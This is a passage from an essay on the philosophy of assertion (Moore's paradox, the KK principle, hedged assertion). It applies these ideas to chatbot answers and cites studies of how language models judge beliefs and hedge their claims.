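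The listener often did not match the speaker. Zheng and colleagues call it a false positive when the listener allows a situation that the same model's speaker has ruled out. Without reasoning, the false-positive rate was between 2 and 34 percent, depending on the family. With reasoning, it rose in every family, to between 27 and 58 percent. The opposite mistake, rejecting the sentence in a situation where the speaker would say it, was less common and changed little with reasoning. Each of the 12 models ran in two modes, and the listener matched the speaker in every situation in only four of these 24 runs.

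Most false positives came from situations like the skywalk, in which p is true and Robin believes the opposite. Haiku's speaker gave the Moorean sentence only 0.07 there, which counted as ruling it out. But when interpreting the sentence, Haiku gave the skywalk 0.15, tied for the highest of the 12 situations.

These rates may exaggerate the mismatch. Zheng and colleagues argue that a false positive can't come from the model's prior expectations, because zero multiplied by any prior is still zero. But 0.07 counts as zero only because of their cut-off, which varied by model from 0.04 to 0.15. Even the best explanation of a very unlikely remark will be unlikely. If Haiku, as listener, had used the figures it gave as speaker and considered all 12 situations equally common, it would have given about 0.09 to the skywalk and 0.23 to teasing. It actually gave 0.15 and 0.12. Those figures would still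 be consistent with its speaker figures if Haiku considered the skywalk situation about three times as common as teasing, which is not absurd.

The reasoning traces are separate evidence for the same conclusion as the false positives. Zheng and colleagues had another model label the steps in 1,741 traces about Moorean sentences. The traces came from all four families and from prompts with no context, the skywalk context or the reading-aloud context. The models named Moore's paradox in 47 percent of the traces and stated that sincere assertion implies belief in 48 percent. When the prompt gave no context, they used one of these points to reject the sentence in 70 percent of the traces. When it gave a context, they mostly accepted the sentence by reinterpreting it, for example by taking the first half as a report of what was in Robin's notes. None of the traces contained an argument from Robin's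 evidence and beliefs to what Robin was entitled to assert.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They also warn that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A philosophy student who knew the paradox would probably mention Moore too, while still having the ordinary sense that the sentence is odd. The traces fit recall better than step-by-step reasoning about Robin, but a model could be doing both.

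Haiku brought up the rule in every skywalk trace and rejected the sentence in 52 percent of them. Whether these rejections are mistakes depends on the choice of norm. The researchers mark them as mistakes, but a defender of the belief norm or the knowledge norm would mark them as correct.

These results cover only the belief form, in English sentences built from a template. When the student's chatbot said that it didn't *know* the Opera House opened in 1973, it used the knowledge form, which the researchers did not test. A model that relies on the rule "assertion implies belief" might well accept that form, because the speaker denies only knowledge. The researchers also did not test the largest proprietary models. They used Claude Fable 5.1 to write the candidate sentences and Claude Opus 5.5 to help sort the situations, but tested neither.

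### When the speaker is the user

Models have had more trouble when the belief is the user's than when it belongs to a third party like Robin. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes. GPT-4o got 98.2 percent right when p was true but 64.4 percent when p was false (for example, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis). On average, the models confirmed 54.4 percent of users' false beliefs, compared with 80.7 percent when the believer was someone called James or Mary.

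Their 2025 journal article extended the study to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 percent for older models. The newer models improved more on beliefs such as Mary's, where the drop was 1.6 percent, compared with 15.5 percent for older models.

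James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes humans use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10 percent".

These mistakes matter for Moore's paradox because the paradox depends on distinguishing "p is false" from "the speaker doesn't believe p". The results for Mary suggest that newer models can make this distinction, but something about the first-person question seems to interfere. A later study tried to identify the cause.

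Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test with different verbs on ten open-weight models, including the four Qwen3.5 models that Zheng and colleagues used. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

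Nguyen and Salim think the models check whether p is true instead of answering the user's question, which is only about a belief. On false claims, answers with a fact-check were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for other answers. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, they told the models that their job was not to check facts. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2 percent.

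That is good evidence that the models can usually identify the belief and that fact-checking interferes. The habit is also understandable, since hardly anyone asks "Do I believe that?" about something they have just said they believe, and a user who did might be asking whether it was true.

A newer or larger model isn't always better at this. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model confirmed only 33 percent of false beliefs expressed with "I believe", while the 27-billion-parameter version confirmed 85 percent and the older Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97 percent. The larger Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which may partly explain its lower score. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, so their results don't show whether the strongest current chatbots still have the problem.

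### Judging a sentence and obeying a norm

None of these tests covers what a model itself asserts. A model could reject Robin's sentence and still break the same norm in its own answers.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, found a gap of this kind in other areas of language use. They compared how well 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether language was appropriate with how well they produced appropriate language. One of their three tasks involved false presuppositions. If someone asks how old the current king of France is, recognizing "There is no king of France" as a good reply is fairly easy. Producing that reply is harder, because the speaker has to notice the false assumption and decide to challenge it.

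Many of the models were much better at judging items than at producing answers to them, and judging an item correctly did not reliably predict answering it correctly. The gap was smaller in the larger proprietary models. Sieker and Zarrieß did not include Moorean sentences, and only three models took the false-presupposition task, so the result is a reason for caution about Zheng and colleagues' models but is not direct evidence about them.

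The simulated speakers don't fill this gap, because they are forecasts of what Robin would say. Checking whether chatbots avoid Moorean sentences wouldn't be enough either, because a chatbot could reject all 200 of Robin's Moorean sentences and still write "1973" without any grounds for it.

A direct test would compare a chatbot's unhedged claims with an independent measure of its grounds for them. To test the belief norm, researchers would need to measure what the chatbot believes, which is awkward if it says it has no beliefs.

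## "It is true, but I may not know that it is"

The chatbot made a strong admission when it told the student that it didn't know when the Opera House opened. A more careful chatbot might write, "It opened in 1973, but I may not know that it did," which only leaves open whether it knows the date. On the usual analysis of "may", "It opened in 1973, but this may be wrong" is a stronger admission than that, although the two sound alike.

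### What "may" means

On that analysis, "it may be that q" means that q is true for all the speaker knows. In other words, the speaker doesn't know that q is false. With K for "the speaker knows that", as before:

may q = not-K(not-q)

For the careful chatbot's hedge, replace q with "I don't know that p":

may(not-Kp) = not-K(not-not-Kp) = not-KKp

The two negations cancel, which leaves "I don't know that I know that p." The whole sentence is therefore "p and not-KKp", which philosophers call a dubious assertion. They usually word it "p, but I don't know whether I know that p." The word "whether" adds that the speaker also doesn't know that they lack this knowledge. This follows if the speaker does know that p, because "I don't know that p" is then false, and nobody can know a falsehood.

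For "this may be wrong", replace q with "not p":

may(not-p) = not-K(not-not-p) = not-Kp

The whole sentence is now "p and not-Kp", the knowledge form of Moore's sentence. The earlier proof still applies, so nobody can know that the sentence is true. A chatbot that gives a date and adds "this may be wrong" has denied knowing the date.

*Iteration and Preservation*, a philosophy thesis from Oxford, instead treats "may", "perhaps" and "I'm not sure whether" as proposals to leave a possibility open. This reading changes little as long as knowing something rules out leaving its opposite open, because someone who properly leaves open that they don't know p then doesn't know that they know p.

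Readers may also treat two nearby expressions of possibility as one. "Could this possibly be a pink fairy armadillo?" means the same without "possibly", an effect linguists call modal concord. Perhaps some readers similarly take "I may not know that it did" as a polite way of saying "I don't know that it did", which would make the whole sentence an ordinary Moorean one.

"May" can also describe a general risk. "Wild mushrooms may be poisonous" means some of them are, and a botanist can say it while holding one that is safe. If "this may be wrong" means answers of this kind are sometimes wrong, a chatbot can say it truthfully about a date it knows.

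### Sosa's objection

Sosa (2008), in *Dubious assertions*, objected that the knowledge norm's explanation of Moorean sentences does not extend to sentences like these. The proof that worked for Moore's sentence now ends differently:

K(p and not-KKp) → Kp and K(not-KKp) → Kp and not-KKp

The last step describes someone who knows that p without knowing that they know it, which is not a contradiction. Deriving one requires the KK principle, the thesis that whoever knows p also knows that they know p (Kp → KKp). But Williamson and several other defenders of the norm reject that principle. Strengthening the norm, so that speakers must know that they know what they assert, would only raise the same question about "p, but I don't know whether I know that I know it."

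Goldstein's *Fragile Knowledge* quotes a conversation by Daniel Greco that makes the oddity easier to hear. Someone says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Asked how they know, they reply that they never said they knew it, but they aren't saying they don't know it either. Maybe they know and maybe they don't, they say, but the question was only when she died.

Switching from a norm to the weaker thesis of K-representation doesn't help. *The Explanatory Power of KK* (Fawell 2022) points out that speakers who assert a dubious sentence represent themselves as knowing p and then deny knowing that they know it. Without the KK principle, it can be true both that they know p and that they don't know that they know it.

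### Does knowing imply knowing that you know?

If the KK principle is true, it immediately answers Sosa's objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reports an argument for it by Jaakko Hintikka. Suppose that knowledge requires conclusive evidence, so strong that no later discovery could give you a reason to stop believing. If your evidence for p left open that you don't know p, you might later discover that you don't, and that would be a reason to stop believing p. So conclusive evidence for p must also show you that you know p. Hintikka intended the argument only for a very demanding, idealised concept of knowledge, and most of what people ordinarily claim to know would not meet it.

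The principle also appeals to internalists, who think people can tell by reflection whether their beliefs are well enough supported to be knowledge. Externalists usually reject it. Reliabilists, for example, hold that knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process, and someone can have a reliable memory with no idea how reliable it is.

Fawell's *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK* describes George, a busy vacuum cleaner salesman who knows how many colours his vacuums come in. George has never considered whether he knows this, so he may not believe that he does. If he doesn't, and knowledge requires belief, then he knows the number of colours without knowing that he knows it.

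Many defenders of the principle adopt a weaker version, on which George is only *in a position* to know that he knows. But Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So* that this version allows someone to know p without actually knowing that they know it. The second half of a dubious assertion reports exactly this, so the weaker principle doesn't make the sentence unknowable. Fawell considers several ways to repair the argument and finds that each needs doubtful assumptions about what being "in a position to know" involves.

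Goldstein and Hawthorne's main argument against the full KK principle concerns a man called Dudley, who says that he has hands but denies that he knows that he knows that he knows, and so on for a hundred levels, that he has them. Dudley only says what he believes, and he never believes what he knows to be false. So he doesn't know that he has a hundred levels of knowledge. If the KK principle were true, it would follow that he doesn't know he has hands. A defender of the principle could accept this, but would then have to hold that philosophers who sincerely disagree with them in this way know nothing.

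According to *Iteration and Preservation*, the KK principle also makes too many sentences unknowable. One is "I don't know whether I know that p", said without claiming that p. If the KK principle is true, people who know p know that they know it, so only people who don't know p can be unsure whether they do. Anyone who knew they were unsure could therefore work out that they don't know p, and would no longer be unsure. So nobody could know that the sentence is true, and under the knowledge norm nobody could properly say it.

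### What people say

People do say things like this. *Iteration and Preservation* quotes a 1955 hearing on the narcotics trade in which a witness repeatedly insists that he isn't sure whether he knows a man called Melvin Sutton. Rudy Giuliani once said that he didn't know if he knew exactly what "rigged" meant. After filming an ending for *Game of Thrones*, the actor John Bradley read that the cast only thought they knew how it would end, and he told an interviewer that he didn't know what he knew.

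Most of these speakers are unsure whether they know a person, know what something is or know how to do something. People much less often say they don't know whether they know *that* something is the case. The thesis has a plausible explanation. "I know that the Opera House opened in 1973" presupposes that it did, so a speaker who wonders aloud whether they know this comes close to making a dubious assertion.

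The other examples still count against the KK principle, because knowing-what and knowing-that are connected. If the only password I can think of is "secret" and I'm not sure whether I know the password, I'm also not sure whether I know that the password is "secret".

The quotations show that people use the second half of the sentence, but none of them contains the whole dubious assertion, and they don't show how common either is. Hintikka thought that ordinary speech offered "plenty of material but little guidance" on the KK principle, and the thesis itself calls for more systematic work.

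### Clunks, clashes and carelessness

Benton, in *Dubious Objections from Iterated Conjunctions*, thinks Sosa was wrong to expect one explanation for both kinds of sentence. Knowing that p is plausibly different from knowing that you know it. If so, a dubious assertion is a case of "p, but I don't know whether q", and such sentences are often fine. Benton uses Keith DeRose's distinction between sentences that clash and sentences that merely clunk. Moore's sentence clashes and nobody can know it, whereas a speaker can know the dubious sentence, which merely clunks.

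In Benton's example, a speaker knows that the Giants won the World Series in 1954, but a friend disagrees. The disagreement makes the speaker suspend judgement about whether they *know*, though they remain quite confident that the Giants won. Benton thinks the speaker can then say, "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know whether I know that." They still can't say, "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know that they did."

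Benton also has a reply for readers who find the dubious sentence improper even here. An assertion has *primary propriety* if the speaker knows what they assert. It has *secondary propriety* if the speaker reasonably believes that they know it and asserts it for that reason. The assertion of the customer who read the time from the stopped café clock had only secondary propriety, because the customer reasonably mistook a lucky guess for knowledge. The baseball fan's assertion may have only primary propriety. The fan is like a driver who crosses a junction without checking the lights and happens to have a green one. Someone who says "p, but I don't know that p" must think that their assertion lacks both kinds of propriety.

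This explains why the sentence sounds odd by appealing to carelessness, without using the KK principle. Williamson makes a similar comparison with an officer who shouts "Stand to attention!" and then adds that they don't know whether they have the authority to give the order.

Fawell objects that the second half of the sentence need not express suspended judgement. Someone can believe that Harrison was the 23rd president and still sincerely say, "I don't know if Harrison was the 23rd president." Similarly, a speaker could reasonably believe that they know p and still say that they don't know whether they do. Their assertion would have secondary propriety, so Benton's account would not explain why it sounds odd. Goldstein suggests that Benton could count speakers as careless whenever they don't *know* whether they satisfy the norm. That would cover the case, but it would also count speakers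 as careless whenever they assert something they know without knowing that they know it. This is close to the stricter norm that Benton wanted to avoid.

Martin Montminy explains the oddity by what happens when someone challenges the speaker. A speaker who doesn't know whether they know p may assert p, but can't properly answer "yes" to "Do you know that?", and so can't defend the assertion. Greco finds it implausible that conversational norms would leave people in that position.

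Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini replies that people can defend a claim without saying that they know it. A football fan may know that Germany didn't win the World Cup in 1982, but become less confident when a companion asks, "Do you know that?" The fan can still answer "I think so" and mention a lifetime of watching football, and most people would accept that as a defence. Ganapini also follows J. L. Austin in comparing "I know" to a guarantee. On that view, Montminy's account requires people to be ready to guarantee whatever they assert. Other speech acts don't have this kind of requirement. A student who conjectures that they passed an exam can defend the conjecture by saying how much they revised, and needn't be ready to assert that they passed.

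Ganapini concludes that the knowledge norm doesn't have to explain dubious assertions, because they are odd in a different way from Moore's sentence. Someone who makes a dubious assertion asserts p but declines to guarantee it. This account fits the baseball and football cases well, but it fits Greco's conversation less well, since the speaker there sounds incoherent and not just modest.

### Goldstein's fragile knowledge

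Goldstein keeps the knowledge norm and argues that dubious assertions are unknowable after all. Instead of the KK principle, he uses a weaker principle he calls Fragility: if you know that you don't know that you know p, then you don't know p.

K(not-KKp) → not-Kp

With Fragility, the proof that failed for Sosa's sentence succeeds. Suppose that a speaker knows "p, but I don't know that I know p":

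K(p and not-KKp) → Kp and K(not-KKp) → Kp and not-Kp

The first step splits the conjunction, and the second applies Fragility to its right half. This produces a contradiction, so nobody can know that the sentence is true, and asserting it violates the knowledge norm.

Fragility allows people to know something without knowing that they know it, as long as they don't discover that they are in this position. Goldstein's example is Jean, who insists that she knows nothing about English history. She has forgotten that she studied it at school, but if someone makes her guess when Queen Elizabeth reigned, she reliably gets it right. She plausibly knows the dates without knowing that she knows them. If she discovered this, Fragility implies that she would either lose her knowledge of the dates or come to know that she has it. Goldstein thinks that discovering a defect in your grounds for a belief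 can destroy your knowledge.

A model of someone judging the temperature shows how Fragility can be true when the KK principle is false. Suppose it feels like 75°F to them. If the real temperature is within 5 degrees of that, they know only that it is between 70 and 80. If it is further away, they know less, and their margin of error is 5 degrees more than the difference between the real temperature and 75.

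Now suppose the temperature is really 81. The margin is 6 + 5 = 11, so they know that it is between 64 and 86. But for all they know, it is 83, in which case the margin would be 13 and they would know only that it is between 62 and 88. So at 81 they know that the temperature is at most 86 but don't know that they know it, and the KK principle fails.

But for all they know, it could also be 75, in which case they would know that they know it is at most 86. So they don't know that they *lack* the second level of knowledge, and Fragility requires them to know this.

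Goldstein acknowledges that the model conflicts with an idea Williamson uses against the KK principle, that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. In the model, if the temperature is exactly 80, the person knows that it is no higher than 80, although they would have been wrong if it had been slightly warmer.

Fawell objects more directly, with the example of someone who wants to be famous for knowing nothing and who, through wishful thinking, can't believe that they know anything, even where their house is. They could notice that they lack this belief and conclude that they don't know that they know where it is. According to Fragility, they would then no longer know where they live, yet they would go on filling in forms correctly and telling friends the address.

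*Iteration and Preservation* raises a problem for both Fragility and the KK principle. "The wall is red, but there might be trick lighting" also sounds odd, though it doesn't mention knowledge. A speaker who sees the wall in normal light and hasn't checked the lamps can apparently know both halves. The thesis suggests that a remark like "there might be trick lighting" makes people consider possibilities they had been ignoring, including that the wall isn't red. "I may not know that p" could likewise make people consider that p might be false. If so, dubious assertions sound odd for a reason that has little to do with levels of knowledge. The thesis acknowledges that it doesn't yet explain why raising one possibility makes people consider the other.

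### A hundred answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which it knows 90 and gets the other 10 wrong, but it can't tell which are which. Then it doesn't know that it knows any particular answer, because if it did, it could tell that this answer wasn't one of the wrong ones.

| | The 90 known answers | The 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer satisfy the knowledge norm? | Yes | No |
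| Is "this may be wrong" (not-Kp) true? | No | Yes |
| Is "I may not know this" (not-KKp) true? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the whole sentence "p, but I may not know that p" true? | Yes | No, because p is false |
| Benton's account, if the model suspends judgement about whether it knows | Primary propriety only | Neither kind |

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. The hedge "I may not know this" is true of all 100, so it doesn't help a user find the wrong ones. "This may be wrong" is true only of the 10 wrong answers, but the model can't limit the hedge to them because it can't identify them. If it adds the hedge to every answer, the hedge is false 90 times.

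That last result will surprise people who think "this may be wrong" is a fair warning on every answer. They probably have in mind the general risk, that one in ten of these answers is wrong, which is true whichever answer the warning accompanies. The "for all I know" reading is standard in philosophy, but another reading may matter more to users.

On Benton's account, a model that suspends judgement about whether it knows each of its 100 answers is careless every time, even though it satisfies the knowledge norm 90 times. If it instead reasonably believed that it knew each answer, all 100 would have secondary propriety, including the 10 wrong ones. It is debatable whether a model that knew 10 of its answers were wrong could reasonably believe this. It would be like an author who stands by every sentence in a book but expects some to be wrong.

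Fragility gives a stranger result if the developers tell the model that it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and it comes to know this. For each answer, the model then knows that it doesn't know that it knows it. By Fragility, it no longer knows any of the 90, so none of the 100 answers satisfies the knowledge norm. The model loses its knowledge of when the Opera House opened because it learned an accurate fact about its own limits. On Benton's view, it could keep that knowledge.

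This assumes that the model can know the other 90 answers despite 10 undetected errors. Defenders of the KK principle would reject the example, since they think a model that knew the 90 answers would also know that it knew them. Anyone who requires conclusive evidence for knowledge, as in Hintikka's argument, would deny that the model knew those answers.

For people who think that knowledge must be safe from error, it matters which questions the model got wrong. If they were all about obscure medieval treaties, its answer about the date of the Opera House may be safe. If it could just as easily have got any of the answers wrong, the model resembles someone driving past 90 real barns and 10 painted fronts that look just like barns. Many philosophers say that this driver doesn't know that a particular building is a barn, even when it is. A reliabilist would ask whether a process that is right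 90 percent of the time is reliable enough, and whether the model used the same process for all 100 answers. An internalist might doubt that the model could know the 90 correct answers if its reasons for the 10 wrong ones seemed just as good.

### Which norm does the oddity support?

On their own, the three norms introduced at the start do not forbid the dubious sentence. A speaker can believe both halves, which satisfies the belief norm, and have good grounds for both, which satisfies the justification norm. Unless the KK principle or Fragility is true, the speaker can also know both, so the knowledge norm loses the advantage it had with Moore's original sentences.

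It doesn't follow that the knowledge norm is false. If Benton is right that the sentence merely sounds awkward and is sometimes fine, a norm that permits it gives the correct result. If the sentence is always improper, the norm must be supplemented, and each proposed addition has drawbacks.

Fawell's own proposal, which doesn't require the knowledge norm, is that people should assert p only if they *believe that they know* p. Someone who follows this rule and asserts "p, but I don't know whether I know p" believes that they know the whole sentence. If they are rational, they also believe that they know each half, so they believe "I know p, and I know that I don't know that I know p." This is itself a Moorean belief, with "I know p" in place of "it is raining." Nobody could know it to be true, and Fawell argues that nobody should believe it.

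This rule explains the oddity without the KK principle or Fragility, and it also explains the plain knowledge form. But it seems harsh on George. If he has no belief about whether he knows the colours of his vacuums, he breaks the rule every time he tells a customer about them. Vollet (2020) defends another norm, which requires certainty by a standard that varies with the context, and argues that it also explains the linguistic evidence for the knowledge norm.

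The oddity of the dubious sentence therefore can't show which of these norms is correct. But it does suggest that hearers expect speakers to have some view about whether they are entitled to say what they say, since "maybe I know, maybe I don't" sounds evasive even when the speaker is right.

For the student, "It opened in 1973, but I may not know that it did" is best classed as a weakened assertion. The chatbot still offers the date, but it couldn't add "indeed, I know that it did" without clashing with the hedge. The assertion is only slightly weakened, because the chatbot hasn't denied knowing the date.

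## "I think so, but I'm not certain": hedges inside an answer

Suppose the student asks whether the architect had left before the Opera House opened, and the chatbot replies, "I think so, but I'm not certain." The chatbot is again making a claim and admitting doubt about it, but this reply sounds normal because "I think" comes with the claim, so the chatbot never makes it at full strength.

In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) ask how committed a speaker would be without the hedge, how the hedge weakens that commitment, and whether the result is still an assertion. They sort hedges into two groups. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I think", "I suspect" and "if I'm not mistaken", express a weak attitude to the claim. Evidential hedges, such as "apparently", "reportedly" and "perhaps", indicate that the speaker has evidence of a kind people usually consider unreliable. "Frankly"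 is not a hedge, because someone who says "Frankly, Jane left the party" is as committed to the claim as someone who leaves the word out.

### Which question is the speaker answering?

The same words can be a hedge in one conversation and the main point in another. Suppose someone says, "Jane probably left the party." If the question was "Who left the party?", the answer is that Jane did, and "probably" is a hedge. A hearer could object, "That's false. Only Jack left." If the question was "Who probably left the party?", the speaker is making an unhedged claim about probability. To object, the hearer would have to say that Jane is unlikely to have left.

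In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk sharpens this test by putting "I don't know" first. Someone who is asked which plant wilted can reply, "I don't know. But I think that the monstera wilted." The same reply sounds wrong as an answer to "Do you think that the monstera wilted?", because the speaker first denies knowing what they think and then reports it.

An answer can also contain more than one hedge. If someone asks "When did it open?" and the reply is "I think it might have opened in 1973", "I think" and "might" together hedge a single answer about the date. If the question was instead "Might it have opened in 1973?", only "I think" is a hedge in that reply, because the question was already about a possibility.

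Chatbot users often ask "Do you think...?" Usually, "Do you think the architect had left?" is a polite way of asking whether the architect had left. The "I think" in "I think the architect had left" is then a hedge, and the student can complain if the architect hadn't left. Taken literally, the question is about the chatbot's opinion, and the same answer is an unhedged report of that opinion. The report could be true even if the architect stayed to the end, and it would be false if chatbots have no opinions.

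A speaker can hedge by citing someone else's position. Van Elswyk's example is "Theresa said that the monstera wilted", given in answer to the question of which plant wilted. A chatbot with web search does this when it writes, "According to a travel site, it opened in 1973." The chatbot gives the date without vouching for it. Adding "and the site is right" would remove the hedge.

### Weaker than what?

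Benton and van Elswyk's main evidence is a contrast between two sentences:

- "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did."
- "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did."

The sentence with "I believe" is fine, but the one without it is another case of Moore's paradox. The pattern reverses when the speaker claims knowledge instead of denying it. "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" is odd because someone who knows has no reason to hedge.

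Benton and van Elswyk conclude that speakers who hedge avoid presenting themselves as knowing what they say. A flat claim represents the speaker as knowing, but a hedge cancels this, so the speaker can add "but I don't know" without conflict. They think the knowledge norm best explains this pattern, since people who lack the knowledge it requires for a flat claim would need another way to express their views.

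The contrast is hard for the belief norm to explain. If a flat claim represented the speaker only as believing it, "Jane left, I believe" should be as strong as "Jane left."

A certainty norm is harder to rule out. "Jane, I believe, left, but I'm not certain" is also fine, and Mandelkern and Dorst find that denying certainty sounds bad after a flat claim, as in their sentence about the squash in aisle 4. By the same reasoning, hedgers would be distancing themselves from certainty. But "Jane left, I'm certain" doesn't sound redundant the way "Jane left, I know" does. The speaker seems to add something, which suggests that the flat claim conveyed knowledge but not certainty.

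Even if knowledge is the right standard, the contrast supports only K-representation, not K-norm, a distinction van Elswyk draws in later work. His silent "I know" could explain the contrast without a norm, because a spoken "I think" would replace the silent phrase.

### Position and responsibility

Benton and van Elswyk propose a "responsibility–position link" to explain how a hedge weakens commitment. People who represent themselves as being in a weaker position towards a claim take less responsibility for it. Knowing is a stronger position than believing, which is normally stronger than guessing.

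We can combine the link with Williamson's comparison between asserting and giving orders. A speaker who asserts p then claims a certain authority and is responsible for actually having it. Someone who says "Jane left, I guess" claims much less authority and so is responsible for less. They don't have to know that Jane left, but it would be wrong to say this if they were sure that she hadn't.

The link doesn't require a norm of assertion. Donald Davidson held that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it, and people are answerable for misleading others about what they believe. On this view, speakers who hedge represent themselves as less confident because they could have made the flat claim and chose not to. This gives a defender of belief some reply to the problem about "I believe". Perhaps the phrase adds nothing by itself, but hearers wonder why the speaker included it.

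Other philosophers define assertion by the commitment alone. MacFarlane holds that whoever asserts p undertakes to defend it, and that representing oneself as believing p is a side effect, since people don't normally undertake to defend what they disbelieve. Benton and van Elswyk object that an act can occur without its side effect in unusual circumstances, whereas the position a speaker represents and the responsibility they take on seem always to increase and decrease together. They also doubt that such theories can explain why changing the represented position would change the commitment.

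A commitment theorist could reply that a hedge changes the commitment directly. The student can ask "How do you know?" after "It opened in 1973", but that question is out of place after "It probably opened in 1973", when the student should ask why this is probable. Van Elswyk uses this difference as evidence about positions, but it could equally show that the speaker has committed to defending an easier claim. These examples therefore don't settle whether the position or the commitment comes first.

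### Is a hedged assertion an assertion?

Asserting, guessing, conjecturing, predicting and swearing are related speech acts. If each represents the speaker as being in a different position, then "Jane, I guess, left the party" is a guess, not an assertion.

Defenders of the knowledge norm need a division like this. If the guess were an assertion, the norm would require the speaker to know that Jane left, so a speaker who was honest about only guessing would still break it. Benton and van Elswyk admit that the division has drawbacks. Each position might need its own kind of act, with one for "I suspect" and another for "I'm fairly sure". They also allow that some features of sentences like "Jane left, I think" may be easier to explain if the sentences are assertions.

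Rachel McKinnon treats all these acts as kinds of assertion. Under her norm, a speaker needs supportive reasons that suit the context, so it can cover both a guess and a sworn statement. Benton and van Elswyk object that this leaves hedging unexplained. If the same flexible norm governs both "Jane left" and "Jane left, I think", it is unclear what the second speaker is hedging against. Her norm would also sometimes permit Moorean sentences that sound absurd.

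Sanford Goldberg's norm of assertion requires knowledge by default, but the requirement can rise or fall with what people in the conversation can reasonably expect of each other. Hedged claims that fall short of the current requirement seem to break the norm openly. Goldberg suggested to Benton and van Elswyk that these might be assertions "by courtesy", which hearers accept because the speaker is trying to help. They answer that a speaker who announces a breach of a rule may be helpful but is still breaking it. That seems right if hedged claims are assertions, which is a reason to think they aren't.

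Either way, "I think it opened in 1973" counts as a weakened assertion, because that term doesn't specify what kind of act the utterance is.

### What the student may believe

Almost all of this concerns the speaker, but van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, asks what hearers may believe when someone tells them something with a hedge.

Van Elswyk starts from the idea that hedges exist to let people share information they aren't sure of and warn hearers of the risk in relying on it. Without hedges, people who didn't know something would have to keep quiet or pretend to know. People also use hedges to protect their reputations and limit their responsibility, but he doesn't think hedging exists for those reasons. If only speakers benefited, hearers would have little reason to pay attention to hedged claims, and the practice would die out.

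He then proposes a *positional norm*, which says that speakers should put p forward only if they are in the position towards p that their words signal. This amounts to the knowledge norm for flat claims and requires less for hedged ones. Hearers may take up a position as strong as the one the speaker signaled, or weaker, unless they have other evidence.

| The chatbot's answer | What the norm requires of the chatbot | What the student may conclude |
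|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1973." | Knowing that it did | That it did, and that this is known |
| "I believe it opened in 1973." | Believing that it did | That it did, without presuming that this is known |
| "It probably opened in 1973." | Evidence that makes this probable | That it is more likely than not |
| "It's possible that it opened in 1973." | Evidence that leaves this open | That it is a possibility |

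The same limit applies when hearers pass a claim on. Suppose a teacher questions a date in an essay that the student got from a chatbot. If the chatbot wrote "It opened in 1973", the student can refer the teacher to the chatbot. If the chatbot wrote "It may have opened in 1973" and the student dropped the hedge, the student has to defend the date alone.

It is less clear that a chatbot's words give the student these permissions. In van Elswyk's account, hearers are entitled to rely on what speakers signal because social norms keep the signals mostly accurate. People come to value honesty for its own sake, criticise those who mislead them and remember who did. For chatbots, training and a company's concern for its reputation would have to keep the signals accurate, and so far the result is imperfect. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers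 and 11.1 percent of their right ones.

The positional norm forbids claiming a stronger position than you have but permits claiming a weaker one. Someone who knows that p also believes it, so they can truthfully say "p, I believe." People do this to be polite or to avoid an argument. Van Elswyk points out that this helps the speaker but leaves the hearer worse off, because the hearer could have had knowledge and gets permission only for something weaker. He adds that it can also mislead, since "I believe" suggests that the speaker doesn't know. A chatbot that put "I believe" before everything it believed would never break the positional norm, but the student could never take anything it said as known.

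### Before, inside and after the claim

Chatbots put hedges in different places:

- Before the claim: "I think it opened in 1973."
- Inside it: "It opened, I think, in 1973."
- After it: "It opened in 1973, but I'm not certain."

At the start of a sentence, "I think" can be a hedge or a report of an opinion, depending on the question being answered. In the middle or at the end, it is almost always a hedge. Van Elswyk notes that "The monstera wilted, I think" is a poor answer to "Do you think the monstera wilted?" because the speaker seems to have misunderstood the question. A hedge in the middle can also narrow the doubt. "It opened, I think, in 1973" suggests that the speaker is unsure of the year but not of the opening.

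"It opened in 1973, but I'm not certain" works differently. The first half is an unhedged claim, so the chatbot still presents itself as knowing the date. The second half is a separate statement about certainty. If knowing requires being certain, the two halves conflict just as they do in Moore's sentence. If people can know things without being certain of them, both halves can be true and proper, but the student still gets a date to rely on and then a reason not to rely on it. A charitable reader would probably take the whole sentence as a weakened assertion.

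Where a hedge comes in the sentence doesn't determine whether it works. "It opened in 1973, I think" is fine, though the hedge comes last. Van Elswyk finds "I might be wrong about this, but the monstera wilted" unacceptable, though the qualification comes first, while "I might be wrong about this, but I think the monstera wilted" sounds normal to him. On his theory, a hedge has to attach a weaker position to the claim itself, as "I think" does and "I might be wrong about this" doesn't.

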